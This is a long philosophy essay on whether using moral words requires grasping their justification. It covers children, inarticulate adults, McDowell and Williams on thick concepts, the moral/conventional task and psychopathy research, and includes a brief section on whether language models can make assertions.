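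The Grounds View also has critics. Borman objects with the survival lottery, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris in which everyone in a society has a number. Whenever one person's organs could save several others, a draw decides who must die to provide them. Suppose the people of another planet live this way. They would condemn a man who hid when his number came up, and they might tell him, "That's not how we do things." Borman thinks their judgment would clearly be moral, although their shared practice plays more than a derivative role in it. Southwood could reply that the lottery is only their way of carrying out a principle about saving as many lives as possible, and that "we" are the people who accept this principle. That seems to explain why they set up the lottery, but it less obviously explains their complaint against the man who hid, since he has also let down people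 who took the same risk for him.

Gaus raises a related problem about justice. Many people think they ought to respect property only if most others do so too, and John Rawls thought it rational to act on principles of justice only on a similar assumption. Gaus argues that, on the view in *Explaining Norms*, such norms cannot be both social and moral. Its defenders might answer that the practice again matters only derivatively, because it is unfair to take advantage of other people's restraint. But if they give this answer often enough, very few judgments will rest on a practice in the way Colin's does.

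Gaus also finds it paradoxical that, on this view, people who hold a moral norm cannot coherently follow it. In the book's sense, following a norm means doing what it requires because the norm requires it. Someone who judges on moral grounds that rape is forbidden doesn't base that judgment on her society having a norm against it. Similarly, Colin follows the ward's norm about washing hands, while Ruth, who washes hers for the patients' sake, only does what it requires. This is an odd use of "follow", but it describes the difference between them rather well.

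A more radical doubt is whether moral judgments are a distinctive kind of judgment at all. *Dissolving the moral-conventional distinction* (Sackris 2024) surveys work in philosophy and psychology that has led many people to deny that they are. If these people are right, Colin can't be missing a special kind of judgment, though he may still be missing the reasons that Ruth has.

### Children and inarticulate adults

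Critics object that requiring a grasp of justification over-intellectualises moral thought, by treating an ordinary ability as if it depended on reflection that few people ever do. A five-year-old girl says it isn't fair when her brother takes both biscuits, but she couldn't say what fairness is or why anyone should care about it. If using "unfair" requires a grasp of justification, she seems only to be making a noise she has learned to make at such moments. Many decent adults are not much better at explaining themselves.

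Conventions may also relieve people of much of this reflection. In *Limited Conventions about Morals*, Ferreira (2017) describes how conventions specify the way to put normative principles into practice. The principle that people should show respect to the dead, for example, doesn't specify whether to cover one's head or bare it. A mourner who has learned the funeral customs can do what the principle requires without ever having thought about it.

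Defenders reply that speakers must be responsive to reasons but don't need a theory of them. Walter, a porter at the hospital, teases the patients he wheels about, and most of them enjoy it. When a confused old man looks frightened, Walter stops at once, and he doesn't join in when two colleagues go on laughing. If someone asks him why, he says, "You just don't." This sounds like Colin's answer, but Walter stopped because of the old man's face, while his colleagues' behaviour would have encouraged him to carry on.

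Brandom requires only practical mastery, which people can have without being able to describe it. Southwood's requirement is also modest. According to Jotwell, almost all of us understand, even as children, the difference between what is wrong and what "just isn't done around here", though we struggle to explain it. Whether young children really understand it is a question for psychologists. Alison Hills sets a higher standard for moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain why an act is wrong, but a person can think that an act is wrong without understanding why.

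The reply meets the objection, but it brings the view much closer to the dispositional one. If Walter shows his grasp of a reason by what he does when the old man looks frightened, then a dispositionalist can add this tendency to those the concept requires. Brandom would still insist that commitments and entitlements concern what people ought to say and do, and that no list of tendencies captures them. But finding out whether Colin has the concept would involve looking at much the same behaviour on either theory.

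Another reply is that learners can take a response to be right before they have any reason to give for it. Ginsborg (2011) develops this idea in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, in answer to Kripke. She denies the assumption of Kripke's sceptic that Jones can't know he should answer 125 until he has established that he meant plus. She thinks Jones can say 125 is the right way to go on, given how he has used "plus" so far, without first saying what he meant by it.

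Her main example is a child who has learned to count by twos only by listening to and copying other people. The child gets to 40 and goes on to 42, although she has never heard this part of the series or doesn't remember it. Someone asks whether she should have said 43. She can't answer that she was adding two, because she doesn't know what 40 plus 2 is, and she may have no idea what the step from 40 to 42 has in common with the step from 38 to 40. Yet we can easily imagine her being surprised at the question and insisting that 42 comes next.

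The child claims that her answer is appropriate, and Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness "primitive normativity". The child can claim it without recognising any rule that her answer conforms to. It is also more than a disposition. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but nobody thinks that it is doing as it ought when it dissolves, and salt doesn't take itself to be doing so. Ginsborg's answer to Kripke is that Jones means plus because he is disposed to give the sum and, when he gives it, takes it to be the appropriate answer given his earlier ones.

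Similarly, the girl who complains about the biscuits may feel that her brother having both doesn't fit how the family has shared things before. She can mean something by "unfair" before she learns to give reasons.

This helps Colin's critics account for children, but it may also help Colin. He too feels that "wrong" is the fitting word for unwashed hands, and if the child needs no reason to mean something by "42", it is hard to see why he should need one. His critics can reply that the child holds on to 42 when an adult suggests 43, whereas Colin would give up his verdict about hands if his colleagues stopped sharing it. He takes his verdicts about both hands and badges to fit what his colleagues say.

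Philosophers also disagree about whether primitive normativity is a stable idea. Ginsborg offers it as a middle way between theories that reduce meaning to dispositions and theories, such as McDowell's, that treat meaning as basic. Alexander Miller argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* that it threatens to collapse into one or the other, and that there is no motive to prefer it to a theory like McDowell's. One possible motive is that, as Thornton (2021) observes in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, theories like McDowell's cannot explain how a child acquires its first concepts without threatening to reduce concepts to something simpler. Thornton examines whether Ginsborg's account can help. It at least describes a stage that a child could pass through on the way to having concepts.

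### Whether language models can join the game

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's theory to argue that language models make no claims of their own. A model's output can enter the game of giving and asking for reasons, for example when a nurse reads an answer, repeats it and has to defend it to a doctor. But only the nurse and the doctor undertake commitments and keep score. Fenoglio attributes this to position rather than ability. A speaker can undertake a commitment only if she belongs to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction her, and in which she bears the consequences of losing her entitlement. He concludes that a model's answers can't show that it has such a position, however good they become.

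The same theory can also support an argument for admitting models. For Brandom, a commitment is a status that people attribute to one another, not a state inside a speaker's head. If users hold a model to what it said earlier, ask it for reasons and treat its next answer as a defence or a withdrawal, they are already keeping score on it. A similar argument appears in the debate about whether machines can assert things. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the same thing in both cases.

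Almotahari thinks that current models cannot assert anything, though his reasons come from Paul Grice's theory of conversation, not from Brandom. A cooperative speaker takes proper account of what her listener wants to know, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. He argues that anyone who shows this respect in a conversation deserves it in return, and that people don't owe it to language models, so the models can't be showing it. This argument will persuade only readers who already agree that people don't owe models this respect.

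Fenoglio's argument is harder to dismiss. People swear at their cars without making the cars responsible for anything, so it can't be enough that users treat a model as if it had commitments. But he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position they now lack, and if they could, his theory doesn't exclude machines in principle. His criterion also has little to do with how well a speaker understands a norm. It would count Colin as a full participant because his colleagues can challenge him, reprimand him and stop trusting what he says, but it would exclude a model that gave Ruth's answers word for word.

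## Whether an outsider could predict how moral words apply

The nurses on Ruth and Colin's ward call it patronising to talk to patients in a baby voice, to finish an old man's sentences or to cut up someone's food without asking. They don't say this about cutting up food for a woman with two broken wrists. A doctor now congratulates a retired judge on eating all her lunch. Colin is the only nurse in the room, so he can't see how a colleague reacts. Could he work out from the earlier examples that this is patronising too?

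If an outsider could predict what nurses would call "patronising" without any idea why they object to it, then even perfect use of the word in new cases would not show that a speaker understands the norm behind it. John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that such prediction may be impossible.

"Patronising" is what philosophers call a thick word, one that describes as well as evaluates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, calling an act bad evaluates it without describing it much, whereas an act can only be selfish if the agent gives herself some priority over others. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams (1985) gives "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude" as examples. He says that the facts control whether such a word applies, and that when one does apply, it often gives someone a reason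 to act.

### McDowell's argument

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who think moral judgments express attitudes and not beliefs about moral facts. Many non-cognitivists explain a thick word as a description with an attitude attached. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, recounts Gibbard's example of a tribe called the Kumi, who have the word "gopa". When the Kumi see someone kill an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is gopa and then glory in it. A visitor who found the killing horrible could apparently learn the word without glorying in what it describes.

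McDowell's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that when people call an act cruel, they detect a feature that the act has whatever anyone values, and then disapprove of it.
2. In that case the feature alone determines which acts the word applies to, and the disapproval does none of the sorting.
3. An outsider could then learn to apply "cruel" to new acts as the community does, without even trying to make sense of the disapproval.
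4. But cruel acts may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise. Even a very long list of them, in neutral language, might not show him how to go on.
5. If so, he could not learn to apply the word to new acts unless he understood the community's evaluative outlook, which is its members' shared sense of what matters and why.
6. We therefore have no right to assume that every moral word combines a neutral feature with an attitude.

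In *Reply*, his 1981 answer to McDowell, Blackburn called the idea in step 4 "shapelessness". A word is shapeless at the descriptive level if the things it applies to share no real similarity that we could pick out without evaluative language. The shapelessness thesis says that evaluative words are shapeless in this way.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes some of the examples philosophers use to support the thesis. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who hurts a patient during a spinal tap isn't. Refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder after all. Croom makes a similar point about courage. Nobody would call a man courageous for slapping every crying baby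 in a hospital because he was trying to read, even though doing so might show great determination.

These examples make the thesis plausible, but they don't prove it. Philosophers generally agree that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some way we could describe neutrally. McDowell claimed that "cruel" might be shapeless even so. As Väyrynen points out, McDowell only meant to remove a prejudice against the idea, and nobody else has argued for it directly either.

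A non-cognitivist may object that if cruel acts share no neutral feature, people who call a new act cruel are not going on in the same way as before. McDowell answers with Wittgenstein's rule-following problem. We imagine that a rule lays down rails, which anyone could trace without sharing our reactions, and that grasping the rule locks a person's mind onto them. McDowell thinks that positing such a mental mechanism does nothing to justify our confidence about her next step, even when she is only adding 2. If arithmetic has no such rails, it is unfair to demand them of "cruel".

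This answers the protest well, but it doesn't show that "cruel" is shapeless. Väyrynen distinguishes what a word means from what it correctly applies to. He thinks Wittgenstein's considerations show at most that we can't find a neutral pattern by reflecting on meaning alone. Suppose utilitarians are right that an act is wrong exactly when it produces less happiness than some alternative. Then "wrong" has a descriptive shape, even though many people who use the word have never noticed it. An outsider who knew the formula could apply "wrong" correctly and still fail to predict what the nurses would say, since the nurses might be mistaken.

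Colin has become good at predicting what his colleagues will say, but McDowell challenges the assumption that he could keep doing this without their outlook.

### Blackburn on shared reactions

Blackburn was willing to grant that moral words are shapeless, but he denied that this refutes non-cognitivism. He compared moral reactions to a sense of humour. Friends laugh at many of the same things, but none of them can say what a pun, a pratfall and a good impression of the boss have in common, except that people find them funny. It would be rash to conclude that they have detected a special property of funniness. Because human beings are complicated, they may react in the same way to things that are otherwise very different.

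On this view, an outsider who didn't share the nurses' reactions would struggle to predict what they call patronising, but only as a man with no sense of humour would struggle to predict when others will laugh. Blackburn and McDowell can therefore agree that the outsider would fail but disagree about whether the nurses detect a moral fact that he misses.

If Blackburn is right, the outsider may need a feeling rather than a reason. Walter, the porter who stops teasing a patient who looks frightened, would do well on new cases because he feels for people, whether or not he could defend his actions.

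Blackburn's reply also suggests a shortcut for an outsider. He could define "patronising" as "whatever makes these nurses wince", which doesn't require him to share or understand their reaction. This is roughly Colin's method. It works when the nurses are there to react, but it doesn't help with the judge and her lunch, because Colin can't tell what would make the nurses wince until he sees them do it.

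### Whether a learner needs a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that moral words can't be shapeless, because people learn them. A child hears "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts and then applies it to new ones, largely in agreement with other speakers. If the acts followed no descriptive pattern, they argued, she would have had nothing to learn from the examples, and her success with new ones would be unexplained.

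The argument begins with a woman who broke a promise. At first we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide she was right. Later we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first opinion. Each time, we change our verdict because of a fact that we could state without moral language. It seems natural to infer that moral competence is an ability to get from such facts to a verdict, and that a finite mind could have this ability only if the facts formed some pattern.

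McDowell's defenders can reply that the examples do have a pattern, which is that they are all wrong, and that the child comes to see it as adults teach her what to care about. This reply is stronger when combined with Blackburn's point about reactions, though it sounds empty by itself. The child has more to go on than neutral descriptions, because she already dislikes pain and minds being left out. These reactions may lead her to group a kicked dog with an uninvited guest before anyone could tell her what they have in common. This would explain how a finite learner picks up the pattern, and why a learner without those reactions might not.

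In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu examines another of their arguments and concludes that they have given no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. He defends the thesis on behalf of moral particularists, many of whom deny that any finite set of principles could specify in descriptive terms when an act is right.

The learnability argument shows that something must explain the child's success, but not that the explanation must be a pattern that someone with no interest in the word's purpose could see. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone being able to state the pattern. People recognise their friends' faces without being able to describe how, so a descriptive pattern might guide the child even if no philosopher ever managed to write it down.

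### Väyrynen's doubt about what is special

Väyrynen accepts that an outsider might be unable to predict how people will use "cruel", but he doubts that this has anything to do with values. We would have trouble saying what all painful experiences have in common without using "painful" or a similar word, yet "painful" isn't an evaluative word. He gives a similar example from biology. Knocking out a gene may not change how an animal develops, because other genes do the same job. The concepts biologists use for bodily structures may therefore have no equivalent at the level of genes and molecules. Philosophers have not even managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms.

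If he is right, the outsider's failure shows only that people need to understand a word to apply it to new cases, and that a definition in other terms may not be able to replace this understanding. It does not show that moral speakers must grasp what justifies their norms.

He also argues that many evaluative words are less shapeless than they look, because what counts as selfish or courageous varies with the context. Suppose people in some conversation count an act as selfish if the agent prefers her own happiness to a much greater contribution to other people's happiness. Once they settle how much greater it must be, anyone can apply the word by comparing the amounts. Even "good philosopher" becomes fairly predictable once a hiring committee has decided how much weight to give clarity, originality and rigour.

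This is convincing as long as the context stays fixed, but someone has to notice when it changes. If the ward gets a box of chocolates and everyone knows that two each is fair, Colin can identify a greedy colleague by counting. But if a nurse takes six for a patient who has no visitors, counting gives the wrong answer, and Colin needs some idea of why the nurses mind greed.

### Williams's observer

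Williams agreed with McDowell that an outsider can't learn a thick word simply as an odd way of sorting neutral features, because how people apply the word to new cases depends on the interest it serves. But he thought an insightful observer could understand the word, and even predict its use, without sharing the community's values. She would have to grasp the word's evaluative point in imagination. In *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, Queloz and Krishnan trace this anthropological interest in thick concepts and their point back to Wittgenstein.

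Suppose an anthropologist who hates violence lives among the Kumi. Gibbard's description of "gopa" doesn't settle whether the word covers a man who poisons an enemy's well while the guards sleep. She asks herself what the Kumi admire. If they admire a warrior's willingness to risk his life, the poisoner probably doesn't qualify, but if they admire cunning in dangerous places, he may. She can imagine admiring either quality, and so make a good prediction, without admiring the killing.

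Williams says that such an observer can report the community's judgments, anticipate them and join in discussions about them, but the concept may still not be hers. She won't say in her own voice that the act was gopa. He compares her to someone outside a school whose pupils have a slang name, "Weeds", for one of the buildings. The school's rules allow only its members to use the name. An outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but if Smith, a pupil, says it, the outsider can add that what Smith said is true. The comparison is imperfect, as Williams admits, because the outsider has another name for the building, whereas the anthropologist may have no independent word for exactly what the Kumi call gopa. Her remarks about what is gopa resemble Raz's detached statements.

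Williams imagines that the people the outsider observes form a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same thick words and hardly ever reflect on them. He argues that if their judgments can be true, they can count as knowledge, because the speakers withdraw a judgment when they notice that they were mistaken about the circumstances. They don't need to have asked whether theirs is a good way to assess people. That question uses very general notions such as "right", and Williams thinks that judgments using such notions are essentially a product of reflection. So a person might know that an act was cowardly without ever considering why anyone should avoid cowardice, but it would not follow that he could use "ought" with as little thought.

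### Understanding the point and endorsing it

McDowell's argument gives little support to the view that people must accept a norm to use its words. Williams's anthropologist rejects the Kumi's values and still predicts their verdicts, but Colin accepts the ward's values and may have nothing to say about the judge's lunch. People seem to handle new cases better when they understand the word's point, meaning what its users care about when they apply it.

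The point of a word differs from a justification of the norm. The anthropologist knows what the Kumi think is glorious about killing outsiders, but she thinks they are wrong and that nothing justifies it. She has grasped the reasons they would give, or would recognise as their own. Anyone who uses McDowell's argument against Colin should therefore require only that he understand what his colleagues think is at stake, not that he know whether they are right.

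The argument also implies that Colin should do well on cases that closely resemble ones his colleagues have already judged, and worse as the resemblance fades, unless he can watch how they react. Ruth should do better on the less familiar cases, and so should an observer who understands the ward's outlook but thinks it sentimental. This result would count against the idea that Colin's training gave him everything he needs to use the word. But if he did as well as Ruth, we still couldn't be sure that he understood the point. Jackson, Pettit and Smith may be right that the examples contain a pattern, and he might have learned it without ever wondering why it mattered to anyone.

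## What children, psychopaths and other speakers show

If the nurses on his ward stopped objecting to unwashed hands, Colin would stop calling them wrong. Psychologists have asked people of all ages about changes like this since the 1970s, when Elliot Turiel designed a test to settle a disagreement with his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg believed that children between about two and a half and six understand wrong behaviour as little more than what gets people punished. On his view, every small child starts out rather like Colin and puts hitting and untidy clothes in the same category, things the people in charge won't tolerate. Turiel suspected that children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones much earlier than Kohlberg thought.

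### Hitting and pyjamas

Psychologists call Turiel's test the moral/conventional task. A researcher describes someone breaking a rule and asks whether the act was wrong and how serious it was. She then asks whether the act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, whether it would be wrong in other places, and why.

Suppose a researcher tells a four-year-old girl about a boy who pushed another child off a swing and hit him. The girl says this was very bad, and would be bad even if the teacher had no rule against hitting or if it happened at a school in another country, "because it hurts". The researcher then describes a child who came to school in pyjamas. The girl says this was wrong too, though less bad, but would be fine if the teacher allowed it or if everyone at another school did it. When the researcher asks why it was wrong, the girl says you're supposed to wear clothes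 to school. Turiel would count her judgment about the hitting as moral and her judgment about the pyjamas as conventional.

Most children answer in roughly this way by age four, and often earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies of this kind. It reports that three-year-olds say hitting is wrong even if parents and teachers allow it, but accept using a teacher's first name if she agrees.

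Children's bodies also react differently to moral and conventional transgressions. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, studied 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 students. Each watched a video in which someone either destroyed another person's artwork or played a game wrongly. In every age group, pupil dilation, a sign of arousal, differed between the two videos.

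These findings count against Kohlberg and help philosophers who require a grasp of justification. A girl who says "because it hurts" has given a reason that doesn't depend on what people at her school do, and Southwood requires no more than that for a moral judgment. So these philosophers can accept that children have moral thoughts, though critics accuse them of denying it.

A dispositionalist can accept the findings too, since the girl's answers show what she is disposed to say if the teacher changes the rule. Someone who thinks following conventions is enough has to explain why she answers differently about hitting and pyjamas. He might say she learned to do so from adults, who tell children that hitting hurts and that pyjamas are for bed, and who rarely say that hitting is allowed today. She could then be repeating what adults say in each case.

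Turiel thought that children work it out. The girl connects the boy's pain with pain she has felt, compares what happened with what would have happened if nobody had hit him, and concludes that people shouldn't hit. The Stanford entry objects that this last step doesn't follow. She may prefer that nobody gets hurt, but she needs something more to get from that preference to a claim about what people ought to do.

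Shaun Nichols proposed in 2002 that children learn all their rules from other people, but think no authority can lift a rule if breaking it arouses strong feelings. He tested this with table manners, because breaking them can arouse feelings without harming anyone. He told people about Bill, who spits into his glass of water at a dinner party before drinking it, and asked whether this would be all right if the hosts had said that anyone could spit in their food or drink. People judged Bill's spitting more like hitting someone than like wearing pyjamas to school, and explained their answers by saying that spitting is disgusting.

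Edward Royzman and two colleagues repeated the experiment and also asked whether Bill's behaviour had negatively affected anyone. Of the participants, 71 per cent said it had affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to condemn him even if the hosts didn't mind. In Royzman (2011), perceived harm predicted condemnation better than negative feeling did, both for spitting at table and for incest between siblings. This is some evidence that people were responding to a reason. But someone who feels sick at the thought of Bill's glass may also be quicker to decide that he has spoiled the evening for everyone else.

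Someone can separate the two kinds of rule without being able to explain the difference. *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* reports that autistic people separate them as well as others do but give poorer justifications. School-aged autistic children, unlike other children, also judge a wrong act more harshly if it made the victim cry. These speakers do worse than others if having the concept of wrongness requires stating a good reason, but just as well if it requires only knowing which wrongs a teacher could permit.

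### Children who enforce the rules of a game

Young children can be just as strict about rules that protect nobody. From around age three, according to *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, they protest when someone breaks the rules of a simple game, even though they have nothing to gain by it. Imagine a boy who has learned a game in which players push a block with a stick. When a puppet uses its hand instead, the boy says it's playing wrong. He doesn't know why players should use the stick, and there may be no reason except that those are the rules.

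Children of the same age protest when someone destroys or throws away another person's property. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, such enforcement benefits the group but puts the enforcer at risk of retaliation. So the boy seems to be criticising the puppet and expecting it to change, not just describing what players usually do.

This favours the view that following convention is enough for at least some uses of "wrong". The boy applies a norm in earnest, as Colin does, and his only basis for it is the example of other players. A dispositionalist can point to the boy's tendency to correct the puppet, and Ginsborg would say that he takes using the stick to be the appropriate way to go on before he can give any reason for it.

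Philosophers who require a grasp of justification can reply that the rule about the stick is like the rule about the badge, since common practice is reason enough for either. On Turiel's task, most three-year-olds don't give common practice as the reason for not hitting people, while Colin does give it as the reason for washing his hands. The reply works, but it limits the view to some norms, since it is no longer plausible that using every normative term requires grasping a justification deeper than common practice.

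### Psychopaths and the incentive to look good

Psychopaths may be an example of speakers who use moral words fluently without understanding them. Psychologists use the term "psychopath" for people with a cluster of traits that includes lack of empathy, guiltlessness, dishonesty and poor impulse control. They usually measure psychopathy with a checklist developed by Robert Hare. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote in 1941 that when psychopaths talk about morality they "say the words, but they cannot understand."

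James Blair tested this idea in 1995. He gave a version of the moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all of normal intelligence and all charged with murder or manslaughter. The stories described schoolyard incidents. The non-psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths responded in the same way to moral and conventional transgressions.

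Many philosophers took this to mean that psychopaths see every wrong as a mere breach of the rules. Neil Levy wrote that for them, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine concluded that psychopaths don't mean what other people mean by moral terms.

But *Psychopaths and blame* points out that Blair's psychopaths made the opposite mistake. Someone who thought like Colin would have said that hitting was fine once the teacher permitted it. Blair's psychopaths tended instead to treat conventional wrongs as moral, saying that these too would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed them, much as someone might insist that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong whatever the teacher thinks.

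One explanation is that the prisoners couldn't tell moral rules from conventional ones and were trying to make a good impression. A prisoner who hopes for release has a reason to condemn everything a psychologist mentions. If he also doesn't know which rules a teacher could suspend, the safest answer is that none can be. But Blair's design couldn't distinguish him from a prisoner who knows the difference and gives the same answers because he thinks strictness will look like reform.

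In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave a list of acts to 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the offenders that half of the acts were moral wrongs and asked them to decide which ones. An offender who called every act a moral wrong would contradict what he had been told and get only half the answers right. Offenders could therefore no longer look good by being strict, and those who could tell the moral wrongs from the other acts had good reason to do so.

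The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. But according to *Psychopaths and blame*, offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist did somewhat worse, and intelligence explained a good deal of the variation in performance.

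The new design is much better than Blair's at removing the incentive to look good, but it also makes the task easier for someone who only follows convention. If Colin were told that half the acts were moral wrongs, he could pick the ones that people get most upset about. He might get every answer right without thinking about the victims. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that psychopaths are ignorant of the distinction, but it can't show how they draw it.

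Studies using other tests have found only small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas in which people can harm one person to save several. Others asked people to rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in the dilemmas and at 0.10 with unusual reasoning. Even the larger correlation would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's decisions.

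In the dilemmas, "unusual" meant being more willing to harm one person to save several. A utilitarian might be just as willing without lacking the concept of wrongness. The analysis did not cover the moral/conventional task, but a 2013 review by Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong covered it and five other tools. They tentatively concluded that if psychopaths have any deficits in moral judgment, these are much subtler than their behaviour suggests.

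Psychopaths may know what is wrong but not care. Maaike Cima and her colleagues drew this conclusion in 2010 after finding that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes a similar pattern in 102 students. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they *would* harm someone for a greater good, but no more likely to say doing so was acceptable.

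Two other findings complicate this picture. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy made little difference to judgments about causing physical harm but more to judgments about causing fear. Some psychopaths may understand that a broken arm counts against an act but not see why terror does. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some American participants said whether they found an act acceptable, while others said whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. If so, their grasp of the conventions is slightly off too, and they haven't simply mastered the conventions without grasping the reasons.

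Age may also matter. SPSP's *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals* reports broader abnormalities in moral reasoning among juvenile offenders than among adults with psychopathic traits. It suggests that the adults may have matured or just learned to present themselves better.

If Blair's original result held up, it would favour the view that speakers must grasp why norms are justified. The psychopaths he studied knew what people forbid, but they seemed to miss the difference that harm makes. Victor Kumar argues that even then, the result would show only that psychopaths lack a full grasp of moral concepts, and that they could still make what he calls "proto moral judgments".

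The later results are easier to explain for someone who thinks following convention is enough. They would expect a person of normal intelligence who grew up among English speakers to learn how to use "wrong", with or without empathy. But the results don't refute the view that using the word requires understanding why norms are justified, because someone might understand exactly why people shouldn't hurt each other and still be unmoved by it.

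Dispositionalists have more to explain if these men really judge acts wrong without any inclination to avoid them. They can reuse their answers to the amoralist, such as that these men use "wrong" in Hare's "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong.

### When the authority allows the harm

Participants in the debate about psychopaths assume that competent speakers treat harming someone as wrong whatever the authorities say. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, suspected that this was true only of the cases psychologists had used. Researchers had designed the task for small children, so its cases involved pulling hair and pushing people off swings. Blair had used such cases even with murderers.

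Kelly and colleagues put nine sets of more varied scenarios on a website, where 1,635 adults each saw one set in two versions. In one set, instructors threatened and physically abused trainee commandos in mock interrogations to prepare them for capture, often leaving bruises or injuries that lasted a week or more. The Pentagon then banned the practice, but one instructor, Sergeant Anderson, carried on. Participants said whether this was OK, and whether it would be OK if the Pentagon had never banned it and his superiors had told him it was acceptable. Five other sets similarly varied whether the act was permitted.

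| What someone did | Called it OK when it was not forbidden | Called it OK when it was forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abused trainee commandos | 58% | 9% |
| Hit someone | 52% | 14% |
| Spanked a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipped someone | 22% | 6% |
| Abused prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulled someone's hair | 14% | 4% |

Time and place also affected participants' judgements. Many thought it was OK for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11 per cent thought was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent thought was OK in the American South.

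The table shows that many competent adults let an authority decide whether a harmful act is OK, but in four of the six cases most people still condemned the act when nobody had forbidden it. Kelly and colleagues were challenging the claim that harm reliably makes people disregard authority. Their figures count against that claim, but they don't show that people usually defer to authority about harm.

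Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza criticised the study in 2009, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. Piazza and Sousa returned to the argument in 2016 in *When Injustice Is at Stake, Moral Judgements Are Not Parochial*. On their view, what matters is whether people see the harm as unjust. A participant might think that commandos roughed up in an official exercise suffer no injustice, because they have agreed to it and may need the practice. This would not mean that she thinks the Pentagon can decide whether injustice is wrong.

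The scenarios also allow another explanation. When Sergeant Anderson abuses trainees after the ban, he disobeys his superiors as well as hurting people. A participant who thinks rough training is fine could condemn him for the disobedience alone. Her answers would then depend on authority because she sees nothing else wrong with what he did.

Kumar offers a different defence. He treats moral judgment as a natural kind, like water or gold, whose typical features usually occur together, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute him. But in 2015 Daniel Fessler and his colleagues studied seven societies, using cases such as wife-beating and rape, and also found large departures from the usual pattern. Critics have disputed that study as well, and the question remains open, according to the Stanford entry.

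Even if the defenders are right about Kelly's cases, the task is a poor test of whether someone has the concept of wrongness, partly because a person can have the concept and still fail. Suppose a woman believes that acts are wrong because God forbids them, and that God could have permitted them. She will say that hitting people would be all right if the highest authority allowed it. Her theory may be mistaken, but when she and an atheist argue about whether hitting is wrong, they are plainly arguing about the same thing. *Psychopaths and blame* raises this difficulty, and adds that even ordinary moral rules can sometimes be waived, as when a boxer gives up his right not to be punched. It concludes that psychologists should stop treating the task as a test for morality as such.

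People can also give the "wrong" answers because the questions are hard. The girl who considers hitting at another school has to imagine different rules while keeping everything else the same. In 2014 Royzman and two colleagues found that American adults who tended to go with their first intuition were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would not be OK even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. These adults may understand "wrong" as well as anyone but not have fully imagined the case.

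On the other hand, someone can pass the task without having the kind of reason it was meant to detect. When Turiel and two colleagues asked American students about incest in 1991, a substantial number said it was wrong in every country and whatever the law allowed, which makes it a moral judgment by Turiel's criteria. But the students typically appealed to what is psychologically normal, to the biological or religious order, or to custom and tradition, rather than to harm, justice or rights. Some apparently treated the norm as independent of all authority and then cited custom in its defence.

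A researcher's own beliefs can also mislead her about which rules are conventional. In the 1980s Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, about a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. The Hindus called this a serious wrong, and their answers fitted the moral pattern, although Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Shweder took this as evidence that people in some cultures moralise acts that hurt nobody. Turiel replied that these Hindus believed the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation. If he was right, they had a reason much like Ruth's, and an observer who didn't know about it would have thought they were like Colin.

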